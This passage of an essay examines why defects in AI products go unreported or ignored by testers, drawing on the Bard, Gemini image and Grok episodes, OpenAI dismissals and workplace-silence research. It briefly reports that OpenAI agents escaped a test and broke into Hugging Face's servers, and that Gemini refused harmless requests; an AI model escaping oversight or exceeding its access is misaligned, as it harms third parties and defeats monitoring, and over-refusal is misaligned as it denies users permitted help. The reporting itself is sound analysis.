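It is less clear who failed to heed the warnings. The formal review matters more here than the famous note, because the note's seven thousand readers could only make a difference if at least one of them could stop the launch. According to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks.

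Gennai disputed this. She told The New York Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

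The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, senior leaders could have received a list of risks without the reviewers' recommendation that those risks were bad enough to stop the launch. If the leaders never heard that recommendation, they didn't overrule it. If they heard it some other way, they made a deliberate choice and should be able to give their reasons. Anyone inside Google with both versions of the document and the meeting notes could quickly find out which happened.

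*Inside Google's Two-Year Frenzy to Catch Up With OpenAI*, a WIRED article, reported that leaders had overruled attempts to delay Bard. According to the summary in Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), Google replied that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against launching. That can be true even if two reviewers did recommend against it, as long as Google thinks reviewers had no such role. Gennai said something close to this in 2023.

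A company can also decide in advance to ignore some kinds of defect by lowering the pass mark. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. Bloomberg reported that Gennai told her group in December 2022 that a score of 80 or 85% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might be enough for a launch, though child safety still needed 100%. A tester who reports bias after such a change may be told that the product has passed.

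Some of Bard's faults probably went unseen rather than unheeded, though. According to Android Authority, reviewers couldn't keep up with its new models and features even by working evenings and weekends. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots, and they may have been right. The testers' complaints show that Bard made serious mistakes, but not that a limited release with warnings was wrong.

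An anonymous channel would not have helped with either Bard or the GPT-4o update. But Bard's launch may well have made staff less candid about later products. Google employees working on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. The company had also introduced guidelines for the mailing lists and internal channels where staff used to voice doubts, saying it wanted to reduce toxicity. Several employees saw the guidelines as a way of policing speech.

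### Gemini's images: three explanations and no verdict

Less than a year after Bard opened, Google added an image generator to the same app. Users who asked for Vikings, popes or Nazi soldiers got people whose race made no historical sense, and Google stopped the app from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate. The model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

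These faults need separate reviews. If the caution grew over time, early testers may have used a version that refused much less. In his post, Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back but didn't mention whether any employee had warned the company beforehand.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, blamed the failure mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess*, a partly machine-written summary of reporting by The Verge, cites insiders who said the bad responses got past testing because Google was rushing to ship. If these accounts are right, the defect was mainly unseen.

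Solana gave a very different account in *Google's Culture of Fear*, which the online publication Pirate Wires ran about a week after the scandal broke. He is openly partisan. He blames Google's diversity policies from the first paragraph and calls the people behind them zealots. His sources are unnamed employees. People close to the project told him the team had received a warning about "overdiversification" before launch, and he reports that Google lost or ignored offers of help from colleagues on other teams. He also writes that almost everyone he spoke to used the phrase "culture of fear".

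These claims don't support a single diagnosis. If somebody warned the team, the warning was unheeded, and at least one person was not too afraid to give it. If fear kept people quiet, the defect was partly unsaid. Both can be true of a large company, but the evidence that fear hid this defect is less direct. The fear that Solana's sources describe concerns hiring, promotion, pronouns and new ideas in general. One right-leaning product manager said he kept his politics to himself because he had a career. Nobody in the article describes seeing a wrong image during testing and deciding not to report it.

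Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, report that 88% of the money Google employees gave to the two main American parties in 2020 went to Democrats. Donors may not be typical of staff, but the figure suggests that it would have been awkward to report racially diverse Vikings as a defect. It doesn't show that anyone kept quiet about them.

According to Android Authority's account of the WIRED article, a former employee said that people testing an uncensored version of the image model had asked for more time because the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They also urged the product team to block images of people. Google would have avoided the scandal by taking that advice, but the testers were worried about nearly the opposite bias, so a reviewer would be wrong to count this as an ignored warning about diverse Nazis. Google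 may even have taken their worry about stereotypes so seriously that it overcorrected. And if the testers used a version without the final tuning, they couldn't have seen the fault that the tuning caused.

| Account | Where the defect would have been lost | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Brin: testing was not thorough | Unseen | Every request for historical people that testers made before launch |
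| Insiders, through Benzinga: Google hurried the launch | Unseen, unless someone asked for more time | The test schedule and any requests to extend it |
| Solana's sources: the team had a warning | Unheeded | The warning, its date and who received it |
| Solana's sources: staff were afraid | Unsaid | Confidential interviews with testers who met the fault |
| Former employee, through Android Authority: testers wanted to block images of people | Unheeded, but about another bias | The request and the product team's reply |

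In a post quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, the pollster and writer Nate Silver called Gemini's behaviour "incredibly predictable" and said that asking for Vikings or ice hockey players was the base case. He wrote this on the day of Google's apology, so hindsight is a concern, but his argument doesn't rest only on knowing the result. If ordinary users often ask for such pictures, a few thousand ordinary test prompts should have included some of these requests.

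The system's design supports the same conclusion. Solana reports that the system passed each request to a second language model, which rewrote it to add a range of ethnicities before any image was drawn. An engineer who knew this could have predicted, without running a test, that a request for a Viking would produce Vikings of various ethnicities. But she might not have considered that a fault if everyone around her saw the rewriting as what made the feature fair.

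The timing counts slightly against Silver. The feature had been public for nearly three weeks by 20 February, the date of the complaint that Quiroz-Gutierrez reproduces. There may well have been earlier complaints that attracted less notice. Still, if a defect that the public could see took weeks to become a scandal, a smaller group of testers might have missed it or thought it unimportant.

The public record therefore doesn't show whether Google mostly failed to see the problem, failed to hear about it or decided to accept it. The extensive testing that Raghavan promised would help mainly if nobody had noticed the problem.

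### Who talks after a failure, and why

Each of these explanations suits someone. Executives probably find it easiest to say a defect was unseen, because the remedy is more testing and no one in particular has to take the blame. Employees look better if it was unheeded, because they can say "we warned them". Hardly anyone gains by admitting that a defect was unsaid, unless they can blame a frightening workplace for their silence. Public accounts will therefore tend to leave out unsaid defects, and those that include them will usually blame the workplace.

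Some people talk to reporters because they want the company to fix the problem and have given up on internal channels. Others have a grievance, a political cause or a reputation to protect, and someone who has just lost an argument about a launch may have all of these. Staff who thought the testing was good have little reason to contact a journalist, so even a large number of critical sources may not be typical of the testers.

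It is worth asking whether the source was there. Block and Reingold quote Shaun Maguire, who said he was "not shocked at all" by Gemini's images. He had worked at Google's investment arm and left in 2019, more than four years before the launch. He may be right about Google's culture as he knew it, but he has no first-hand knowledge of how the company tested this product, and it is easy to be unsurprised afterwards. (The investment arm called his claims about its hiring and promotion baseless.)

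Separate articles may also describe the same event. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former senior employee says that executives took shortcuts to launch Gemini. But the article treats Gemini and Bard as one product, and the review it describes, in which Gennai allegedly edited the reviewers' responses, appears to be the Bard review of March 2023. A reader who treated the article as new evidence about the image generator's failure would be counting the Bard review twice. Google replied that the claims were old and reflected a single former employee's view.

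The same source said that requests for an ethics review went into an online form with no alerts and usually no deadline, so a request could sit unread while the reviewer was away. Anyone with access to the form could check this, so it deserves more weight than his claim that executives no longer cared about fairness, which nobody can check directly.

Solana's account appeared in a partisan outlet, which is a reason for caution but not for dismissing it. Testers whose views are unpopular at work may trust only a writer who shares those views, so Solana may have heard from people who would never have spoken to Bloomberg. He also had a strong incentive to choose quotations that supported his case. A dated message about the images from before the launch would matter more than either consideration, but his article doesn't quote one.

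### Grok: almost nothing to go on

The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Members of both houses and both parties signed the letter. The case is almost the political reverse of Gemini's, since Musk had set out to build a chatbot that wasn't "woke".

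The explanations differ on where the fault lay. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. On 9 July Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he complained of "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the underlying system that the instructions are meant to steer. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

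A review would first have to establish where the fault came from, because that affects what testers could have seen. If the late-night update introduced it, someone who tested Grok on 4 July couldn't have found it. If it was in the foundation model, testers might have been seeing milder versions of it for months.

The public knows very little about what xAI's staff tested before either change, what they saw or whether anyone objected. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that X users, not the company, were the first to spot earlier problems with Grok. That is equally consistent with testers missing the problems and with testers noticing them but keeping quiet. The article also cites internal documents in which the people labelling xAI's training data were told to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid racism and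 antisemitism. Staff whose employer is visibly worried about one kind of slant might find the opposite kind awkward to report, but the documents don't show that anyone did.

The history of earlier fixes is slightly more informative. In May 2025, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis killed six million Jews. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks to stop anyone from changing Grok's prompts without a review. If old instructions came back in July through a different piece of code, as xAI said, a check on prompt edits might not have caught them. That would make the July failure at least partly unseen, though only xAI's records could confirm it.

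The legislators asked xAI whether its evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any signs of antisemitism and, if so, why the company had released the updates. Those questions cover defects that were unseen or unheeded. But if testers had seen antisemitic posts and not reported them, an executive could honestly answer that there had been no signs, so it would also have been worth asking whether anyone had spoken to the testers in confidence.

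## How to judge what a tester risks by speaking up

Testers interviewed in confidence will tell the truth only if they think it is safe to do so. A company's general reputation is a poor guide to a tester's risk, since someone whose job is almost completely secure may sit next to a contractor whose renewal will be decided in three weeks. It is better to start from research on silence at work and then look at the tester's own position, including who reads her reports and who decides her pay.

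### Why employees stay quiet

In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a complainer or troublemaker. Many also feared damaging a relationship. About a quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and roughly as many feared punishment, such as losing a promotion or their job.

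Forty interviews can't give precise percentages, but they show that people stay quiet over much smaller risks than dismissal. A company that can prove it has never fired anyone for a bug report has therefore dealt with only part of the problem. The customer support worker in the memory example probably doesn't expect to lose her job, but she may not want to be known as the person who spoiled the launch.

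James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked at where such fears come from in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). They ran four studies, starting with interviews at a large high-technology company and going on to surveys of working adults elsewhere. They found that people follow unspoken rules about when speaking up is unsafe, often without having seen anyone punished in their current job. Five rules stood out:

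- The boss will take criticism of a product or process personally.
- Anyone who raises a problem needs solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up harms a career.

In the surveys, people who believed these rules more strongly kept quiet more, even after the researchers allowed for other causes of silence.

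The second rule is especially harmful in AI testing. Many defects first appear as one strange answer that the tester can't reproduce, and a conscientious tester may not report it until she can make a solid case. The OpenAI testers who said in 2025 that GPT-4o felt slightly off broke this rule, and they were right. A company can weaken the rule by telling testers that it wants reports of single, unexplained oddities. The other rules are harder to change because testers bring them from earlier jobs, and a friendly manager can't undo them quickly.

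Feeling powerless also made people more likely to stay silent in research by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, which UNLEASH (2026) cites in an opinion piece about workers who hide their use of AI. A listener who seemed open made them less likely to stay silent. So if a testing group mixes senior engineers with contractors, the engineers' candour is weak evidence that the contractors are being candid.

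### Separating fear from futility

Testers who are afraid and testers who have given up both file nothing. In the filing rule given earlier, a fearful tester expects more personal harm from reporting, while one who has given up sees less chance that a report will lead to a fix.

Morrison's 2023 review, *Employee Voice and Silence*, discusses evidence that speaking up and staying silent aren't simple opposites. A tester can file twenty reports a month and still hold back an important one. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan examined the difference in 2021, partly by pooling the results of earlier studies. They found that how often people spoke up depended more on whether they thought they had any influence than on whether they felt safe, and that the reverse was true of how often they held something back.

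If that holds for AI testing, a company that starts fixing bugs promptly will receive many more reports but may still not hear about defects that are awkward to report. An auditor should therefore not treat a large number of reports as evidence that staff feel safe. She should check what kinds of defect they describe and whether any of them would have annoyed someone senior.

Two interview questions can help to separate the motives for keeping quiet. The first is whether the tester would have reported the defect if nobody could ever have learned her name. The second is whether she would have reported it under her own name if a fix had been certain. A yes to only the first suggests that she feared the consequences of speaking up, while a yes to only the second suggests that she thought a report would change nothing. If four of the five testers who admitted keeping quiet about the memory feature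 say yes only to the second question, the company should spend money on answering reports before it spends any on hiding names. People aren't very good at predicting what they would have done, so the answers are only a guide to what to try first.

### The survey behind the 82% figure

Mousicos (2026) reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns in internal meetings. The figure, which began to circulate in October 2026, comes from a survey that Movchan Agency ran and published on its own blog.

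The headline is narrower than the agency's question, which Mousicos describes as covering concerns over safety, capability or accuracy. The 82% would include somebody who once thought a benchmark score looked too good and said nothing in the meeting, as well as somebody who hid a dangerous failure.

The question also covers any occasion, however long ago, and questions of that kind produce high figures. Suppose a worker has had 16 concerns in her career and raised each with a probability of 90%. The chance that she kept quiet at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A worker who has had only two concerns, and raised each with a probability of 42%, would have about the same chance of having kept quiet. The first is a candid colleague and the second is not, yet the survey can't tell them apart. (According to Mousicos, 54% had kept quiet more than once, which narrows the possibilities a little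 but still doesn't give a reporting rate.)

The comparison with Milliken and her colleagues is more informative, because they got 85% from a fairly similar question in 2003, from employees who had nothing to do with building AI. The 82% figure is therefore no evidence that AI companies are worse than other workplaces. They may be, but showing it would require asking comparable people in both the same question.

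The survey also can't show how many people stayed quiet because speaking up seemed pointless, since the agency asked only about silence that "felt professionally risky", in Mousicos's paraphrase. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was a reason for 42%, and fear of losing their shares in the company was a reason for 40%. These answers are still useful because both fears concern money and future jobs more than colleagues' disapproval. Fear of blacklisting is not unreasonable in an industry with a few large employers.

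How the agency found its respondents matters more than how many there were. If it invited people to a survey about silence on AI safety, those with a story to tell would have been more likely to answer, and a larger sample would not correct that bias. "AI worker" could also mean anyone from a researcher at OpenAI to a chatbot salesperson. Before quoting the 82% in an audit, an auditor would need the sample size, the recruitment method and the survey's full wording from the agency. Without those details, it is reasonable to believe that many people in AI have kept quiet about something at least once, but that was likely even without the survey.

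AIWI, an independent nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed its own survey of insiders more carefully. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the survey, AIWI doesn't record IP addresses, and respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. These measures should make honest answers safer. Self-selection remains a problem, because people who seek out a whistleblowing nonprofit's survey are unlikely to be typical.

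The figure is lower in a survey of people who use AI at work rather than build it. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that the AI vendor Writer found three in ten employees didn't feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, because they feared retaliation. The gap between this 30% and Movchan Agency's 82% is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because Writer asked how people feel now and Movchan Agency asked whether something had ever happened.

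### What OpenAI's contracts used to put at stake

For most testers, the largest sum at risk is probably unvested equity, meaning shares that the company has promised but will hand over only if they stay. Suppose a tester has $300,000 of it and thinks there is a 2% chance that an unwelcome report will eventually lead to her losing her job. Her expected loss is $6,000. If she also sees a 20% chance of losing a $10,000 bonus, that adds $2,000. Losing the equity is a tenth as likely as losing the bonus, but it adds three times as much to her expected loss. She could reasonably keep quiet about a defect that she finds merely irritating.

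Until 2024 OpenAI's leaving terms went further. Departing staff who refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company could also lose their vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused to sign and said the equity he was giving up was 85% of his family's net worth. Whistleblower Network News reports that Vox obtained and published the agreements in May 2024, and that in July The Washington Post revealed a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements were illegally restrictive. By then OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms and released most former employees from them.

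These terms limited what people could say after they left, but didn't stop anyone from filing a bug report. They could still have affected testing, because a tester who knows she may have to sign away her right to criticise the company has less leverage when her manager ignores her.

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes its claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, the signers asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements covering risk-related concerns, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public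 after other routes have failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while several former colleagues gave theirs. Four people are a tiny sample, but this pattern is what we would expect if the risk depends on still being employed.

### Disputed dismissals

In spring 2024, OpenAI also fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relayed a report by The Information. Aschenbrenner gives a different account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says he sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident, and that the company reprimanded him and later fired him for sharing a document that contained nothing confidential. He also says the company told him explicitly that he would have kept his job if not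 for the memo.

Landymore reported in Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had fired the executive Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026, after she opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* gives her title as vice-president of product policy. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The order of events is compatible with either account, since someone who opposes a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a complaint as a pretext.

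The dismissals that drew the most attention came around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out. The company gave no details and said its work required a high degree of trust.

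The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors who all favour stronger outside oversight, gives more detail on the other two researchers. Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

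Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", though they were still asking for the facts.

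None of these accounts describes someone losing a job for filing an ordinary defect report. Aschenbrenner went to the board, Beiermeister opposed a product as an executive, and the October dispute was mainly about contact with outsiders. At least on this evidence, a tester who writes in her team's bug tracker that the assistant leaks private details is much safer than any of them.

The October dismissals could still make her more careful, because nobody outside the dispute knows what the company was punishing. Staff who follow the rules on information have little to fear if OpenAI's account is right, but if Korbak's is right, doing an assigned job with an outside evaluator can get someone fired. A cautious employee who can't tell which account is true will avoid both the forbidden conduct and anything that resembles it. The researchers told OpenAI's oversight groups they feared the company's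 messages about the dismissals had weakened a culture of open disagreement. They aren't neutral witnesses, but outside evaluators who interview OpenAI's testers should probably expect more guarded answers than they would have received in September.

Dismissals can also remove the people who speak first. If the team of ten with thresholds from 0 to 9 loses its tester with threshold 0, for whatever reason, nobody reports anything, even though the other nine are no more afraid than before.

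An auditor checking whether a company used its rules as a pretext for firing a critic should compare how it treated other people who broke them. Suppose 40 employees broke the rules by using disappearing messages with outsiders in the past year, and six of them had publicly opposed a launch. If the company fired three of the six critics and one of the other 34, the dismissal rates are 50% and 3%. The critics might have shared more sensitive material, and safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do. The difference therefore wouldn't prove pretext, but the company should have to give the auditor a specific explanation for it.

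### Warnings that changed nothing

The same letter from the House Democrats contains better evidence that speaking up was futile than that employees were afraid to do it. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

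On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the replay, so the monitors might have done less well in July. The replay still suggests that the two employees had asked for something that could have worked. Anyone who heard about their exchange with the executives would have learned that a correct warning can be overridden to keep to a schedule, and a promise of protection from retaliation would not address that problem.

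Employees who think internal reports are futile don't always stay silent. In a letter to OpenAI about its nondisclosure agreements, US Senator Grassley (2024) cited a Washington Post article in which employees said the company had "squeezed" safety protocols for the launch of GPT-4o. According to Grassley, this prompted several current and former employees to speak out. If a company ignores internal reports, employees may take their concerns to reporters instead.

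### Google's jokes and what they prove

However, some employees seem to feel safe criticizing their company's tools. In 2026, Google employees openly mocked the company's AI tools on an internal board, in front of colleagues and managers, and Google said that it wants such criticism. People terrified of their employer don't usually do this. Mockery is also better than silence, because each joke that gets a laugh shows other employees that they aren't alone in thinking a tool is bad, and so helps end pluralistic ignorance.

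A tester who jokes about a clumsy coding assistant risks very little. Hundreds of colleagues have made similar jokes, so even someone who speaks up only after many others have can join in. The tester can say he was only joking, and nobody has to move a date or spend money in response. A tester who tells a vice-president, nine days before launch, that a feature harms users in distress has none of these protections.

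Loud criticism may achieve little. Google staff were openly rude about Bard before its launch in 2023, and some of those working on ethics still concluded that speaking up was futile.

An auditor could learn more from such a board by sorting a few months of jokes by subject. If there are 300 about bad code and none about political slant or an executive's favourite feature, staff may have seen no such problems, may not find them funny, or may not dare to joke about them. The auditor could then check which defects appear on the board but not in the bug tracker. If forty people laughed at a fault that nobody filed, at least some of them had noticed it and didn't report it. This comparison gives the company a rare direct view of unreported defects, which it will lose if it starts policing the jokes.

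People's feedback also depends on who will use it. Some employees have reported pressure to inflate figures for how much AI improves their productivity. An engineer might mock a tool on the staff board and then tell his manager that it saved him six hours. His willingness to joke about the tool wouldn't show that the figure he gave his manager was honest. Anyone who needs to know how much time a tool saves should measure it from dated work on comparable tasks, and keep the result out of the engineer's appraisal.

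Staff can also distort their feedback to make a model look worse. Fortune (2026) describes a survey by Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence in which 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, with some tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. The survey covered office workers in general, and Writer has an interest in the subject because it sells AI tools to companies. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that every harsh report took courage, since a tester who fears that a model will replace her may have a motive to exaggerate its faults.

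### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor can learn a good deal about a tester's risk from existing records. She should ask for them before the interviews so that she can tell when a manager's answer is wrong.

| Question | Record to ask for | Sign that speaking up is risky |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees a report, and can they tell who wrote it? | The channel's list of members, including people who joined later | The person who proposed the feature reads reports with names attached |
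| Who sets the tester's pay and promotion? | The names of everyone who contributed to her last review | One of them earns a bonus for launching on time |
| What happened to the last person who objected? | That person's role, rating and pay a year before and a year after | The person did worse than colleagues in similar jobs |
| How much unvested equity does she have, and who can stop it vesting? | The grant and the standard leaving agreement | It is worth more than a year's salary, and her manager can end her employment |
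| Has criticism ever delayed a launch? | A dated report from a tester and a dated decision that cites it | The only delays followed a public incident |
| Whom may she talk to outside the company? | The written policy and the penalties for past breaches | Staff can't say where the line is |

If nobody can name a person who objected, the company may have had no serious disagreements, but after twenty launches it is more likely that people kept them private. In the third row, dissenters should be compared with their colleagues, since flat pay is not a penalty in a year when everyone's pay was flat. The last row depends partly on legal protection for whistleblowers, which varies by place.

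The fifth row is the hardest to fake and the most informative about whether speaking up is futile. OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by the time the lawmakers wrote, but only after a series of public incidents. A four-day delay to a minor launch because one tester objected would be less impressive, but more relevant as evidence that a company's testers can change a decision.

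Contractors need a separate set of answers. The fourth row may understate their risk because they rarely hold equity. A manager can often get rid of them by letting their contracts run out, which leaves no dismissal in the records. The auditor can instead ask for renewal rates and compare contractors who filed serious reports with those who didn't.

Finally, the auditor should ask testers and managers the same questions separately, because a tester acts on what she believes about her risk. Suppose the head of testing can name two launches that the company delayed after staff complaints, but none of eight testers has heard of either. The company has then behaved better than its testers think, and they will keep quiet until someone tells them about the delays.

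## How to build a testing team that reports failures

A manager who makes it safer to report failures will probably first see more failures reported. Amy Edmondson came across this effect in the 1990s while studying drug errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. She expected better-led units to have lower error rates, but their rates were higher.

### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

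Trained investigators, working independently of Edmondson, looked for errors over six months, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential written reports. The rates ran from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Edmondson surveyed the nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 of 289 replied. Across the eight units, the error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with how well staff thought their nurse manager coached them. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the units came in exactly the same order on both measures.)

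Good managers were unlikely to be causing the errors, so Edmondson looked at how each error had come to light. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, and 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. With only eight units, the second correlation could easily be chance. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking matched the error rates closely, with one clear exception. The manager of the most open unit thought it vital not to punish people for mistakes. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had harmed a patient said her manager's reaction left her feeling "on trial".

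The study can't show which units were safest for patients, because nobody knows how many errors each unit made, and staff reports can miss most of them. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported.

### Two teams with the same defects

A low number of reports from model testers can come from a good model or a frightened team. Suppose two teams each test a different product, and each product starts with 40 defects. Both teams notice every defect, but team A reports 80% of them and team B reports 25%. Engineers fix every reported defect, and each new version brings ten new ones.

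| Version | Team A: present | Team A: reported | Team A: left | Team B: present | Team B: reported | Team B: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

On the first version, team A's product looks three times as bad as team B's. By the fourth, both teams report ten defects, so a manager would think the products equally good, but team B's product ships with about ten times as many defects as team A's.

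The counts will always converge like this if the assumptions hold. With n new defects per version and a reporting rate of r, the number of defects present settles at n ÷ r, so the number of reports settles at r × (n ÷ r) = n. In the long run, the count depends on how fast engineers add defects, not on how candid the testers are. Most of the thirty defects left in team B's product would be awkward to report, because testers would report the easy ones sooner or later.

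To tell the teams apart, the company needs its own version of the chart review. Someone outside both teams could read 200 randomly chosen test sessions from each and list the defects. If she finds 20 per team, and team A had reported 15 of its 20 but team B only five, team B is underreporting. Its testers may be missing defects, withholding them, or both, so she would still need to ask them in confidence what they saw.

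A manager can also put a few known faults into a test version and see how many the testers report. She should tell them beforehand that she does this, partly because secret traps would make them trust her less. The warning also makes embarrassing faults easier to report, since she might have planted them. Some of the planted faults should be awkward to report, because planted crashes only measure how readily the team reports crashes.

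### Measuring whether a team feels safe

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tested her idea on a larger scale at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, in sales, production, management and product development, and asked two or three managers outside each team to rate it. Her scale has seven statements, which people mark from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Four of them are:

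- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "People on this team sometimes reject others for being different."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

Members of the same team tended to agree about how safe their team was, and their ratings differed from those of other teams, as expected if safety is a property of the team. Safer teams also did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and questioning assumptions. Safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour when members rated their own teams, but 35% when outsiders rated them. The first figure is probably inflated, because people who are happy with their team tend to rate it highly on everything. Teams with more learning behaviour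 also got better performance ratings from outsiders.

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. Safety correlated with learning behaviour at 0.62 for individuals and 0.52 for groups, but with voice, or speaking up, at only 0.31. Voice is the outcome closest to filing an awkward report, and a correlation of 0.31 means that safety accounts for about a tenth of the variation in it. A high score on Edmondson's scale is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that a team is reporting what it sees.

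### How far to trust this research

Most of these studies are correlational and rely on self-reports. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between psychological safety and individual task performance was 0.40 when someone rated the performance and 0.07 when it was measured objectively. The correlation was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals have tended to publish stronger results. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a team may feel safe because its work is going well.

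A randomised trial gives better evidence that a manager can change how safe a team feels. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, divided about 1,000 teams at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis into three groups. Managers in two of the groups received emails asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings for six weeks. Psychological safety rose by 2.2% compared with the control group when the emails advised managers to discuss each employee's own needs and aspirations. The rise was smaller, and could have been chance, when the emails advised them to remove obstacles to people's work. The 2.2% effect is small, but the treatment was only a few emails, which some managers probably ignored. The trial measured safety through surveys, so it doesn't show whether a testing manager would get more bug reports.

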